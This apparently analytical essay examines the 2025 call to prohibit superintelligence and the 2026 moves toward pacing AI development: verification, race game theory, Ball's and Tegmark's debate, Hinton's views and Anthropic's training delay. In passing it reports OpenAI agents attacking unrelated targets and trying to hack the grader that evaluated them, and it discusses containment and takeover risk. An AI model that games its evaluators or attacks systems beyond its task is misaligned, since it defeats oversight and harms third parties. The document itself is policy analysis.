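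A delay need not mean stagnation either. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo about the plan, wrote that the economy would still roughly double every year. That figure is a speculative forecast by people promoting the plan, but it shows how fast they expect AI to change the world even with the delay.

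A critic could reply that only superintelligence can bring the greatest benefits. If it would cure most diseases, people would die in every year of delay whom it could have saved, and a prohibition might last far longer than six months. The signers would then have to argue that the danger outweighs those lives.

Their answer also assumes that companies could keep building everything short of superintelligence. Ball doubted this. He expected that by about 2030 an AI would have solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, sped up several sciences and become a better programmer and legal reasoner than anyone alive. He thought such a system could well be safe, but feared that a legal definition of superintelligence would cover it. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond wrote, in a comment that thezvi reproduced in *The Pacing of the Frontier* in August 2026, that AI had already reached "spikey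 forms of superintelligence in math and cyber". The preamble's definition would exclude such uneven systems, but legislators might not keep that distinction.

### Rivals

Hinton's argument that China would carry on if America stopped applies as much to a ban in one country as to a pause in one country. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, used it against the 2025 statement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes his view that a ban by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". He pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) supports a worldwide halt but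 accepts that China would carry on if only America stopped, and estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

The change of target matters when two countries might stop together. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The paper rejects this picture. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) also rejects it and calls the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each country prefers to stop if the other stops and to race if the other races, so stopping together is stable once both expect it.

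A prisoner's dilemma plausibly models the contest that the pause would have interrupted, but a race to superintelligence might destroy the winner as well as the loser.

Roussel and colleagues worked out how bad that outcome has to be. In their model, each of two states either races or pauses. If a racing state wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, which ruins both. A state that pauses avoids that risk but is more likely to lose to a rival that races. Take two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about what it takes to win. Their formulas then give these results:

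- If the catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, both states race.
- If it is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race.
- If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each state pauses even if the other races.

The middle range is wide, so trust could decide the outcome in many cases. But the model favors a moratorium by assuming that a state that pauses can later build superintelligence without risk. Two of the paper's seven authors are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute. The paper concedes that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited. It treats the cost of a catastrophe as an objective quantity and leaves to future work the states' differing beliefs about that cost, which may well be the biggest obstacle.

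### An illustration: what a state believes about the risk

Suppose two states have agreed to a halt. One of them would gain 50 by secretly breaking the agreement. Inspectors would catch it with probability q, in which case it would lose 100. These numbers are invented for illustration.

Under a pause on models too weak to cause a catastrophe, a state that cheats gains 50 and has a probability q of a penalty of 100, so its expected gain is 50 − 100q. The state complies only if that is zero or less, so q has to be at least 0.5. Under a prohibition on superintelligence, cheating also carries a probability r of a catastrophe in which the state loses 400, so the expected gain before any penalty is 50 − 400r.

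| Probability of catastrophe (r) | Gain from cheating before any penalty | Chance of detection needed (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the pause) | 50 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 30 | 0.3 |
| 0.125 | 0 | None |
| 0.15 | −10 | None |

At r = 0.15 the state loses by cheating even if nobody is watching, which is the best answer to the charge of inconsistency. A person could think a pause on ordinary models would collapse without reliable inspectors, but a ban on superintelligence might hold because breaking it is foolish.

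However, a true r of 0.15 will not deter a state that believes r is close to zero, and informed people disagree enormously about the risk. Shapira asked both debaters for the probability of a catastrophe on the scale of extinction if governments added no further regulation. Ball put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01 per cent. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90 per cent. These are only rough stand-ins for r, but in the illustration a state that accepted Ball's figure would need to be watched almost as closely as under a pause, while one that accepted Tegmark's would expect to lose at least 310 by cheating.

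Ball's figure is low partly because he doubts that superintelligence would be all-powerful. *What if superintelligence is just weak*, a reply to one of his essays, answers that an AI needs only to be better than people to defeat them. The reply is right that an AI would not need to be all-powerful, but a government cannot learn from that whether r is nearer 0.01 or 0.5. No experiment has settled the question, and the two governments would have to answer it separately.

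A sceptical government can also remove a worried one's reason for restraint. Suppose state A believes r is 0.15 and state B believes it is 0.01. B will cheat unless q is at least 0.46. If A expects B to build superintelligence anyway, and the first to build it ends the race, A's cheating no longer adds a risk of catastrophe and only changes which country's laboratory takes the risk. The 400r term then drops out of A's decision, so A must be monitored too, even though it still believes the danger is real.

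Even if both states agree about r, one may still cheat, because it counts only its own losses from a catastrophe that would hurt both. At r = 0.1, cheating is still worth 10 to the state that does it, before any penalty, but the other state loses 40 on average.

Tegmark expected China to believe the risk was real because its leaders like control. He said Elon Musk had told him about warning Communist Party officials in 2023 that a superintelligence, not the party, would run the country. Within a month, according to Tegmark, China introduced its first AI regulations. This account is second-hand, and China may have had other reasons to regulate chatbots. Alibaba's announcement suggests that Beijing is at least willing to let a large company pursue superintelligence openly.

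The illustration also assumes that the models covered by a pause are harmless. That was reasonable for the model after GPT-4, but it becomes less reasonable as AI improves. By August 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, quoted by thezvi, thought AI was already so dangerous that it was irrational for anyone at a frontier laboratory to work on making it more capable. If he is right, people at these laboratories have the same self-interested reason to comply with a pause on frontier models as with a ban on superintelligence.

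### Checking compliance

Inspectors would enforce the prohibition much as they would have enforced the pause, by looking for large training runs, since a laboratory could train a superintelligence on the chips it uses for a chatbot. Because the prohibition has a narrower target, inspectors may have fewer cheats to catch, but catching them would be no easier.

The prohibition makes inspectors' job harder in one way. The penalty of 100 in the illustration only works if somebody can punish the cheat afterwards. A country that had built a superintelligence and kept control of it might have little to fear from sanctions, and if it lost control, punishment would be pointless. So inspectors would have to find the project before it succeeded.

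Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think this is practical because frontier AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. In their draft treaty, intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips through supply-chain records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, powerful AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant ways to monitor them remotely.

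This answers Hinton's doubts about verification in more detail than the pause letter did. It is most convincing for large training runs. To detect the secret research Hinton worried about, the draft relies on intelligence gathering, interviews and whistleblowers, and on the hope that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. A small team working on a better algorithm would be much harder to find than a data centre.

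The means to verify a prohibition also do not exist yet. In 2026 IFP, a Washington think tank, was still recommending that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats feasibility, especially between countries, as one of the hard questions about restraint, but also argues that political will could change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world. With enough political will, governments could pay for inspectors and let them into data centres, but political will alone could not reveal secret research.

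### The trigger

The 2025 text improves on the 2023 one in its choice of target, since even a critic who thought GPT-4 was the wrong place to stop can hardly deny that superintelligence is worth fearing. But a law has to restrict something that people do, and superintelligence is a result. A laboratory starting a training run does not know exactly what the finished model will be able to do, so the law would have to determine which runs to forbid before anyone knows whether they will produce superintelligence.

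Mowshowitz reads the statement as covering actions with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence. Somebody would then have to estimate that chance for each run and decide what counts as substantial. Suppose regulators allow any run with a 1 per cent chance of producing superintelligence. If the chances are independent, ten such runs carry a combined chance of nearly 10 per cent, and fifty carry a chance of about 40 per cent, so regulators could apply the rule perfectly and still fail to prevent superintelligence.

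Superintelligence may not come from a single decisive training run. Hammond described companies close to automating the whole cycle of AI research, with models helping to build their successors at an explosive pace. Each model might be only a little better than the last, and companies might keep most of them for their own use. A rule that applied only when a company released a product would not cover those internal models.

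The draft by Scher and colleagues describes what the 2025 prohibition could look like in practice. They acknowledge that "nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous AI capability levels", so as a precaution they propose banning every new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. By their figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. A company could keep using such models but could not train another on that scale.

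The draft also has to stop progress that doesn't come from more computation, because better algorithms would erode any fixed limit. If the computation needed for a given result falls to a third each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a run at the 10²² limit could match today's 10²⁴ run in a little over four years, and nobody would be monitoring runs below the limit. Hassabis's worry about ever cheaper computing applies here too. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on AI algorithms as well as training. They also want to halt progress before AGI, because an AGI that could do AI research might quickly produce superintelligence.

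In this form, the prohibition would require far more than the pause did. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would limit research and put nearly all large collections of AI chips under inspection, possibly for decades. They accept that this would mean giving up beneficial capabilities. The statement does not commit its signers to this draft, and a government could set the limits higher, but that would increase the chance of stopping too late.

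### Ball's dispute with the signers

Ball, who had helped write the AI Action Plan while serving in the Trump White House, called the statement counterproductive and silly, and said that a version with practical details "would not feel nice to sign". He argued that somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible unless there was global coordination. That would require governments to create a global body powerful enough to stop everyone, which he thought would itself be dangerous.

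He also objected to the condition for lifting the ban. In the debate with Tegmark, he argued that researchers cannot learn by speculation whether a superintelligence is safe. They would have to build at least large parts of it and test them in a constrained setting. A law that forbade this work would prevent anyone from meeting the condition, and one that allowed it only for an approved group would create a monopoly or a global cartel. Hinton had similarly said in 2023 that people would need to experiment on AI to learn how to control it.

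The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a statement of intent is useful before anyone knows how to carry it out. It lets people see how many others share their concern and then develop specific plans. He also doubted that the plan would take the form Ball imagined, and asked why even that would be worse than doing nothing. Ball answered that if the signers had simply said "we shouldn't do this ever", he would have said nothing. His concern was the "until proven safe" condition.

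Kokotajlo was surprised, since he took the condition to be a concession to people like Ball. Taken literally, Ball's position is odd, because a permanent ban would need the same global enforcement and would block even more research. It makes more sense if Ball heard "never" as a moral declaration and "until proven safe" as a proposal for a regulator. On that reading, he didn't mind people expressing a value, but he objected to their endorsing a regulator without describing it.

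Simeon Campos, founder of the French nonprofit SaferAI, disputed both of Ball's premises. He argued that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without centralising power, and that developers can prove safety before they build. He thought some arrangements offered more safety with less centralisation than the one Ball had described. He is right about existing bans, but most of them still work despite occasional violations, while a ban on superintelligence might fail after one. Proving safety before building is also easier for a bridge or a reactor, whose engineers know how such things fail, than for an AI whose makers do not fully understand how it works.

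Tegmark compared the statement to calls for a ban on child labour, whose supporters did not first have to define "child" or "labour". Ball replied that a child labour law is far easier to implement, and that he and Tegmark disagreed about the nature of intelligence and superintelligence. In the debate, Tegmark said the statement was deliberately vague because he wanted public agreement to create the political will for experts to settle the details.

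Tegmark then said that a law need not define superintelligence. He suggested it could instead list unacceptable harms and require companies to show independent experts that their systems would not cause them, as drug makers must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He cited thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that he said had caused more than a hundred thousand American babies to be born without arms or legs. In fact, the FDA had kept the drug off the American market, and most of the victims were born elsewhere, so the actual history supports his argument better than his version does.

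Ball thought the comparison failed because AI is so general. An aviation regulator asks a manufacturer to prove that a plane's parts meet particular standards, not that the plane will never crash, and he could not see what the equivalent would be for a system that does almost anything. He also expected interest groups to take over the process. He said the Supreme Court would vote 0–9 on whether a hypothetical GPT-7 would take over the world, but a panel that included trade unions might block the same model because it threatened jobs. Tegmark agreed that this was a real danger. He said he would be happy to begin with one light rule requiring companies, before they launch a system, to make a good quantitative case that it will not overthrow the American government.

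That rule is much easier to accept than the global body Ball feared, but it would not do what the statement calls for. It is an American rule about launching systems, whereas the signers asked for a prohibition on developing them. A company could lose control of a superintelligence before launching it, and a laboratory abroad would be free to build one.

The draft treaty supports Ball's claim that a powerful institution would be needed. Scher and colleagues would put a council led by the United States and China in charge, with inspections, sanctions and, if those failed, other means to disrupt a forbidden project. They concede that governments could abuse such powers, but argue that control of an aligned superintelligence would otherwise rest with perhaps one to ten people, which would be a greater danger to freedom. That comparison again depends on how powerful a superintelligence would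 be. Calling the council unchecked is also an exaggeration, since the United States and China are rivals and each has good reason to watch the other.

Ball's worry about research is partly right too. Under the draft, scientists could still study existing models but could not train much stronger ones to test whether their safety methods still worked. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a single AI project under global monitoring. These conditions give researchers a way to resume that work, but the project would be close to the sanctioned monopoly Ball warned about.

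Ball did not oppose every slowdown. By August 2026 he had signed a letter about preparing to pace frontier AI, and he described the slowdown he had in mind as temporary.

### Whether it is a ban

Ball said in his closing remarks that Tegmark had not spent much time defending the statement itself. Tegmark had mostly defended safety standards. Russell also presented the statement as a call for safety standards when he denied, in Hardin's press release, that it was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

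Other signers read the statement as a call for a ban. In the same release, Tegmark said that "experts want to ban it". Mary-Anne Williams, a professor at UNSW Sydney, wrote in Asia Times that the statement was "a short, unequivocal call for a global ban" rather than for a temporary pause. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* opened by describing it as a call for a ban and reported Russell's denial two paragraphs later.

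Russell has a point about the usual sense of "ban". The law forbids companies to sell a new drug until they have shown it is safe enough, and nobody calls this a ban on drugs. Under the 2025 text, superintelligence could likewise become legal one day. Russell was right if he meant only that the prohibition need not be permanent.

A drug company with good evidence can go ahead while its competitors wait. An individual developer has no such route under the statement, because the prohibition binds everyone until both conditions are met. The demand for public support is not a safety measure, since the prohibition would remain if researchers solved every technical problem but the public still did not want superintelligence. Russell's reading of "prohibition" therefore works only if one sets that condition aside and treats the scientific consensus as something like a licence.

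The two readings currently forbid the same thing, because nobody can show that a superintelligence would be safe. They would differ once a developer claimed to know how to make one safe. Under Russell's reading, a regulator would examine the claim, while the plain wording would also require public support.

### What the narrower target settles

Someone who rejected the pause because it would delay useful AI, or because GPT-4 seemed the wrong place to stop, could sign the prohibition without contradiction. They would still have to accept that enforcement may require limits on much weaker systems, and both objections would then apply again. Someone who thought that rivals would never stop could also sign consistently if they expected governments to believe in the risk of catastrophe. The objection about checking compliance is the hardest to reconcile with signing, because the statement does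 not mention verification and its target is no easier to inspect than the pause's. Someone who still held that objection would need either some confidence that inspectors could verify compliance in time or, like Alexander, a different view of what a signature is for.

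## January to December 2026: what the signers said as slowing AI became a mainstream proposal

In May 2023 Hinton had called a pause unrealistic because companies and countries would keep competing. By the summer of 2026 many employees of those companies wanted help slowing the competition, and before the end of the year one company had postponed a training run. Hinton supported some of this, though he also said AI development would not stop.

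### Employees ask for the means to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing progress at the frontier without stopping it. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers, some of them senior executives, wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development "if it ever becomes necessary". In the text that Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wrote that the leading companies believed they "could be close to automating AI research", after which progress might be too fast for anyone to check the results.

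The pause letter's signers had wanted certain training runs to stop immediately, and the signers of the 2025 statement wanted to prohibit superintelligence. The employees asked only for the ability to slow down later. Their request is much easier to accept, even for someone who doubts a slowdown will ever be needed. It also addresses a weakness in both earlier texts, since a government needs time to develop ways of checking compliance before any halt can work. But somebody still has to decide when to slow down, and a government could develop these tools without ever using them.

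"Pacing the Frontier" also drew different signers from the superintelligence statement. Only about 15 laboratory employees had signed the statement, whereas 1,224 had signed the petition a day after its release, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Altman told reporters that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI and that OpenAI had helped to shape the petition's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In 2023 he had criticised the pause letter, which set its limit at OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI could have used its role in the wording to keep out promises it did not want to make, so its endorsement is weak evidence that it would accept a halt.

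Axios also reported that the signers accepted that no single laboratory could slow down alone. Hinton had made this argument about Google and Microsoft in 2023 and concluded that it was silly to sign petitions for a halt. The signers, who were employees of the competing companies, concluded that they needed a government to act on all the companies at once.

Leo Gao, who signed the superintelligence statement while working at OpenAI, may or may not have signed this letter. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) copied the list of signers on the first day, when 267 of the 1,134 were anonymous, so a missing name would not show that someone hadn't signed. Dean Ball had signed a letter about pacing by August, probably this one. Mowshowitz called this letter the most important open letter in years and endorsed its full text. He was encouraged that such a letter could win this much support. He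 had not read the superintelligence statement as a call to pause, so he could support both without changing his mind.

### Amodei's essay of September

Dario Amodei had signed the extinction statement but not the superintelligence statement. On 12 September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task, in an incident that affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had also tried to hack the "grader" evaluating them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire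 internet.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

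The second step has a legal problem because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. Wood (2026), in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*, reported that Amodei accepted that companies would need government support, including antitrust waivers. A joint pause in 2023 could have run into the same problem, which is another reason to doubt that the laboratories could have arranged one on their own.

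Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Apart from that, his first two steps are quite close to the pause letter's call for shared protocols and outside auditors. Yet he thought pausing or slowing AI had "made little sense" in 2023, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people significantly. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought an extra year or two with today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

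Hassabis had also doubted that a pause would make AI safer. Amodei's explanation works well for alignment research but less well for the pause letter's other demands. Governments could have set up a regulator or learned to track computing power without powerful models to study, and work on either in 2023 would have made pacing easier in 2026.

Other company leaders were also moving toward support for a slowdown. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already written that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Musk and Altman publicly backed parts of Amodei's proposal, according to SBS News' *As world experts sound the alarm on AI, what will Australia do?* (2026).

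### Hinton on slowing down

Hinton had already warned in June that people were creating beings that would soon be much smarter than themselves, according to *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026). On ABC Radio in Australia, he called Amodei's warning sensible, Wood reported on 14 September. Hinton said that most experts now expected AI to exceed human intelligence within a decade, and that nobody knew whether people could keep such systems under control. He said it would be foolish to build them until somebody had solved that problem.

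Hinton's remark is very close to the superintelligence statement's condition about safety and control. He did not mention the statement, and he was speaking almost eleven months after he signed it. But the remark makes it more likely that he signed because he agreed with its substance, rather than only to express general alarm.

Wood presented Hinton as joining the calls for AI companies to slow down. Hinton had still been arguing against a slowdown in early 2024, so his view had probably softened. The change is smaller than the headline suggests, because Amodei proposed to keep training models, and someone can support that while still thinking a pause is hopeless. Hinton's main concern had not changed. He told ABC that a superintelligent system could do irreparable harm in too many ways for anyone to list, and that the task was to make sure it never wanted to.

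### Approval before release

On 16 September Hinton spoke at a briefing on AI that Bernie Sanders led for US senators, according to KUAR's *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed* (2026). He came away slightly more optimistic about politics, though he pointed out that the senators who attended were the ones already worried about AI. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) reported that he also came to favour an idea raised there, that AI companies should have to prove a product is safe before releasing it, as drug companies do. Tegmark had made a similar proposal in his debate with Ball.

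He explained this on 6 October on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions*. He said that a drug company has to convince the FDA, which costs something like a billion dollars, and that AI companies should face at least that requirement. ifeng quoted these remarks in *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), and Shibu reported the proposal in *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026).

According to Huxiu, Hinton repeatedly said in the same interview that AI could not really stop, because it had become too valuable in science, medicine and education and the economic interests behind it were too strong. He also did not think the risks were a reason to refuse to use AI. He said he had discussed a 30-year-old idea for an algorithm with GPT, which designed and ran the experiments in minutes, work that would once have taken a week. In 2023 he had also cited AI's benefits in making both points.

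He was now much more worried about time. According to ifeng, he guessed that things would become far worse in about one or two years, though he called this speculation. He pointed to the many ways people were already using AI to improve AI. A week later he told the Guardian that "we only have a couple of years to adapt" to the "alien beings" people were creating (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

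If Hinton is right that only a year or two is left, the approval process he proposes would probably come too late unless somebody also slowed development. Congress would have to create the regulator, and the regulator would have to work out what counts as proof of safety. Drug trials, for comparison, commonly take years. Hinton therefore has a stronger reason to support pacing than he had in 2024, although he is not on record as making this argument.

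### The bus and the containment letter

In the Guardian interview, published on 13 October, Hinton also answered Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Huang had said that all of Hinton's predictions were wrong, and that his estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity was "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said nobody would get on a bus after hearing that it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing.

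Huang is right that no scientific method produced the figure, which Hinton himself had called a wild guess. But the bus argument works about as well at 5 per cent as at 20. Its weakness is that a passenger who stays off the bus is safe, while a country that refuses to build superintelligence is still exposed to whatever its rivals build. The comparison is therefore a better argument for everyone refusing together, as the superintelligence statement's signers wanted, than for one country refusing alone.

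Hinton's estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity remained inconsistent. He told ABC, much as he had said in 2025, that the honest range was well above 1 per cent and well below 99. Five weeks later, the headline of Alpañés's (2026) El País interview, *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, quoted him: "I'm not a doomer. I think there's a 1% chance it will destroy us". That is far below the figure Huang had attacked. The headline should not be treated as a new estimate, and none of these numbers is a sound basis for an account of his views.

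On the day of the Guardian interview, Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in an open letter calling for an international body on AI containment. Constantin reported that the body would set standards for containing AI models that can hack and record containment failures. In *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, Nichols (2026) connected the letter to several recent security incidents and reported that its signers wanted AI breaches made public. Bengio had previously signed two broader requests, the pause letter and the superintelligence statement.

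### Whether Hinton's positions fit together

| What Hinton supported | What it would restrict | Could a company still build a superintelligence for its own use? |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it |
| Pacing, September 2026 | The speed at which companies improve their models | Yes, but later |
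| Approval, October 2026 | Release of products that nobody has shown to be safe | Yes, unless the rule also covers use inside the company |
| Containment standards, October 2026 | How companies confine models that can hack | Yes, if it could contain the system |

A government could meet all of these demands by banning superintelligence, slowing the development of weaker systems, requiring companies to prove those systems safe before selling them, and setting rules for containing them in the meantime. Anyone who thinks the danger is close has good reason to ask for all four, because the easier measures may be adopted sooner.

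The easier measures cannot replace the prohibition. The OpenAI agents attacked other computers while their work was still being graded, so requiring approval before release might not have prevented the incident. Hinton's comparison with drugs could be extended to testing, since American companies also need the FDA's permission before they test a new drug on people. The containment letter addresses the same period before release. But neither measure would forbid a company to train a superintelligence it believed it could confine.

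Hinton's prediction that AI will not stop is harder to reconcile with the prohibition. The two are compatible, because companies could keep developing AI without developing superintelligence. But he thinks AI will continue because it is so useful and so much money depends on it, and many companies expect superintelligence to be even more useful and profitable. If those pressures are too strong for anyone to stop AI now, he needs a reason to think they would weaken later. The most promising one is his 2025 point that no country wants AI to take over, but he seems not to have used it to defend the prohibition.

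He sounded gloomier in November, when TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off* quoted him as saying that people might have been better off never developing AI. That remark is consistent with his prediction that AI is here to stay, but harder to reconcile with his view in May 2023 that stopping would be a big mistake. Sina's *AI教父”最新警告* (2026), reporting a second Guardian interview, led with his warning that AI could tear society apart.

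At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that month, he shared the programme with Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, described their speeches as a "three-year alarm bell" about AI outsmarting human control. A few days later he told Channel 4 News that he was pleased that Anthropic was warning about the dangers of its own technology (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

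### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay applied to pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei wrote that the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company wanted to improve its alignment work and the security of the model's weights, and no incident had prompted the decision.

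Anthropic's decision to put off a training run is good evidence against the strongest form of the 2023 claim, that competition leaves a laboratory no choice but to carry on. OpenAI had already paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios, and ifeng reported that it had shelved its newest model after testing because of doubts about whether the model would follow instructions and respect limits on its permissions. But OpenAI's pause followed an attack by its own agents, and the models Google had held back years earlier, as Hinton pointed out in 2023, were already finished. Anthropic delayed the training itself, as the pause letter's signers had wanted, while its competitors were free to carry on.

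It was still a much smaller step than the one they had asked for. Six weeks is less than a quarter of six months. One company, Anthropic, chose the length itself, and its researchers kept working. Unless the outside evaluators report on the delay, outsiders depend largely on Anthropic's account of what it delayed and why.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that in the model from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thought this was a slight underestimate. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, and the model that Anthropic starts training in January can use whatever its researchers have learned since November.

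Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model for research on making AI more capable. According to Lifland, this would do more than the training delay if the company kept it up as AI took over more of the research. It would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The waiting period applies to each new model, and it delays the process by which AI speeds up its own development.

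These figures come from a model of events that have not happened, and the group that built it wants a much longer halt. They also don't measure what Amodei said the delay was mainly for. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its model weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. The delay may also put Anthropic at a real disadvantage. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race in which the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Hinton had recommended a similar shift in 2023 as his alternative to a pause.

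### The rivals

Amodei did not think that his company's delay had made a general pause more realistic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believed that authoritarian states must not build it first, that it would bring benefits, and that people could build it safely. Hinton had also objected to a pause as both infeasible and undesirable in May 2023, though he was much less confident about safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserted, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

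Kokotajlo's group disagreed with Amodei more fundamentally. Lifland wrote that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. The group wanted American AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious. It then wanted the government to try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies should resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead. This position is consistent with Kokotajlo's signature on the prohibition. Hinton had argued in 2023 that China would carry on if America stopped, whereas the group thought that stopping first might persuade China to stop too.

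As with the prohibition, the outcome of a pause depends on what Chinese leaders believe about the risk. A pause that gives up part of the American lead could reassure leaders who already fear superintelligence, but it would give leaders who are more confident a chance to catch up. Amodei estimates that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week halt to all American progress would use up about a ninth to a quarter of that lead, and a six-month halt would use up at least half. A company's willingness to accept a six-week halt therefore doesn't show that it would accept a six-month one.

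Anthropic's delay is no evidence of how Chinese laboratories would respond to a longer one. Yao and Zhang both work in Beijing and signed the call for a prohibition, so they would be well placed to comment, but their views on pacing are not established. The White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomed. The hotline may help the two governments trust each other, but reporting an incident does not commit either to slowing down.
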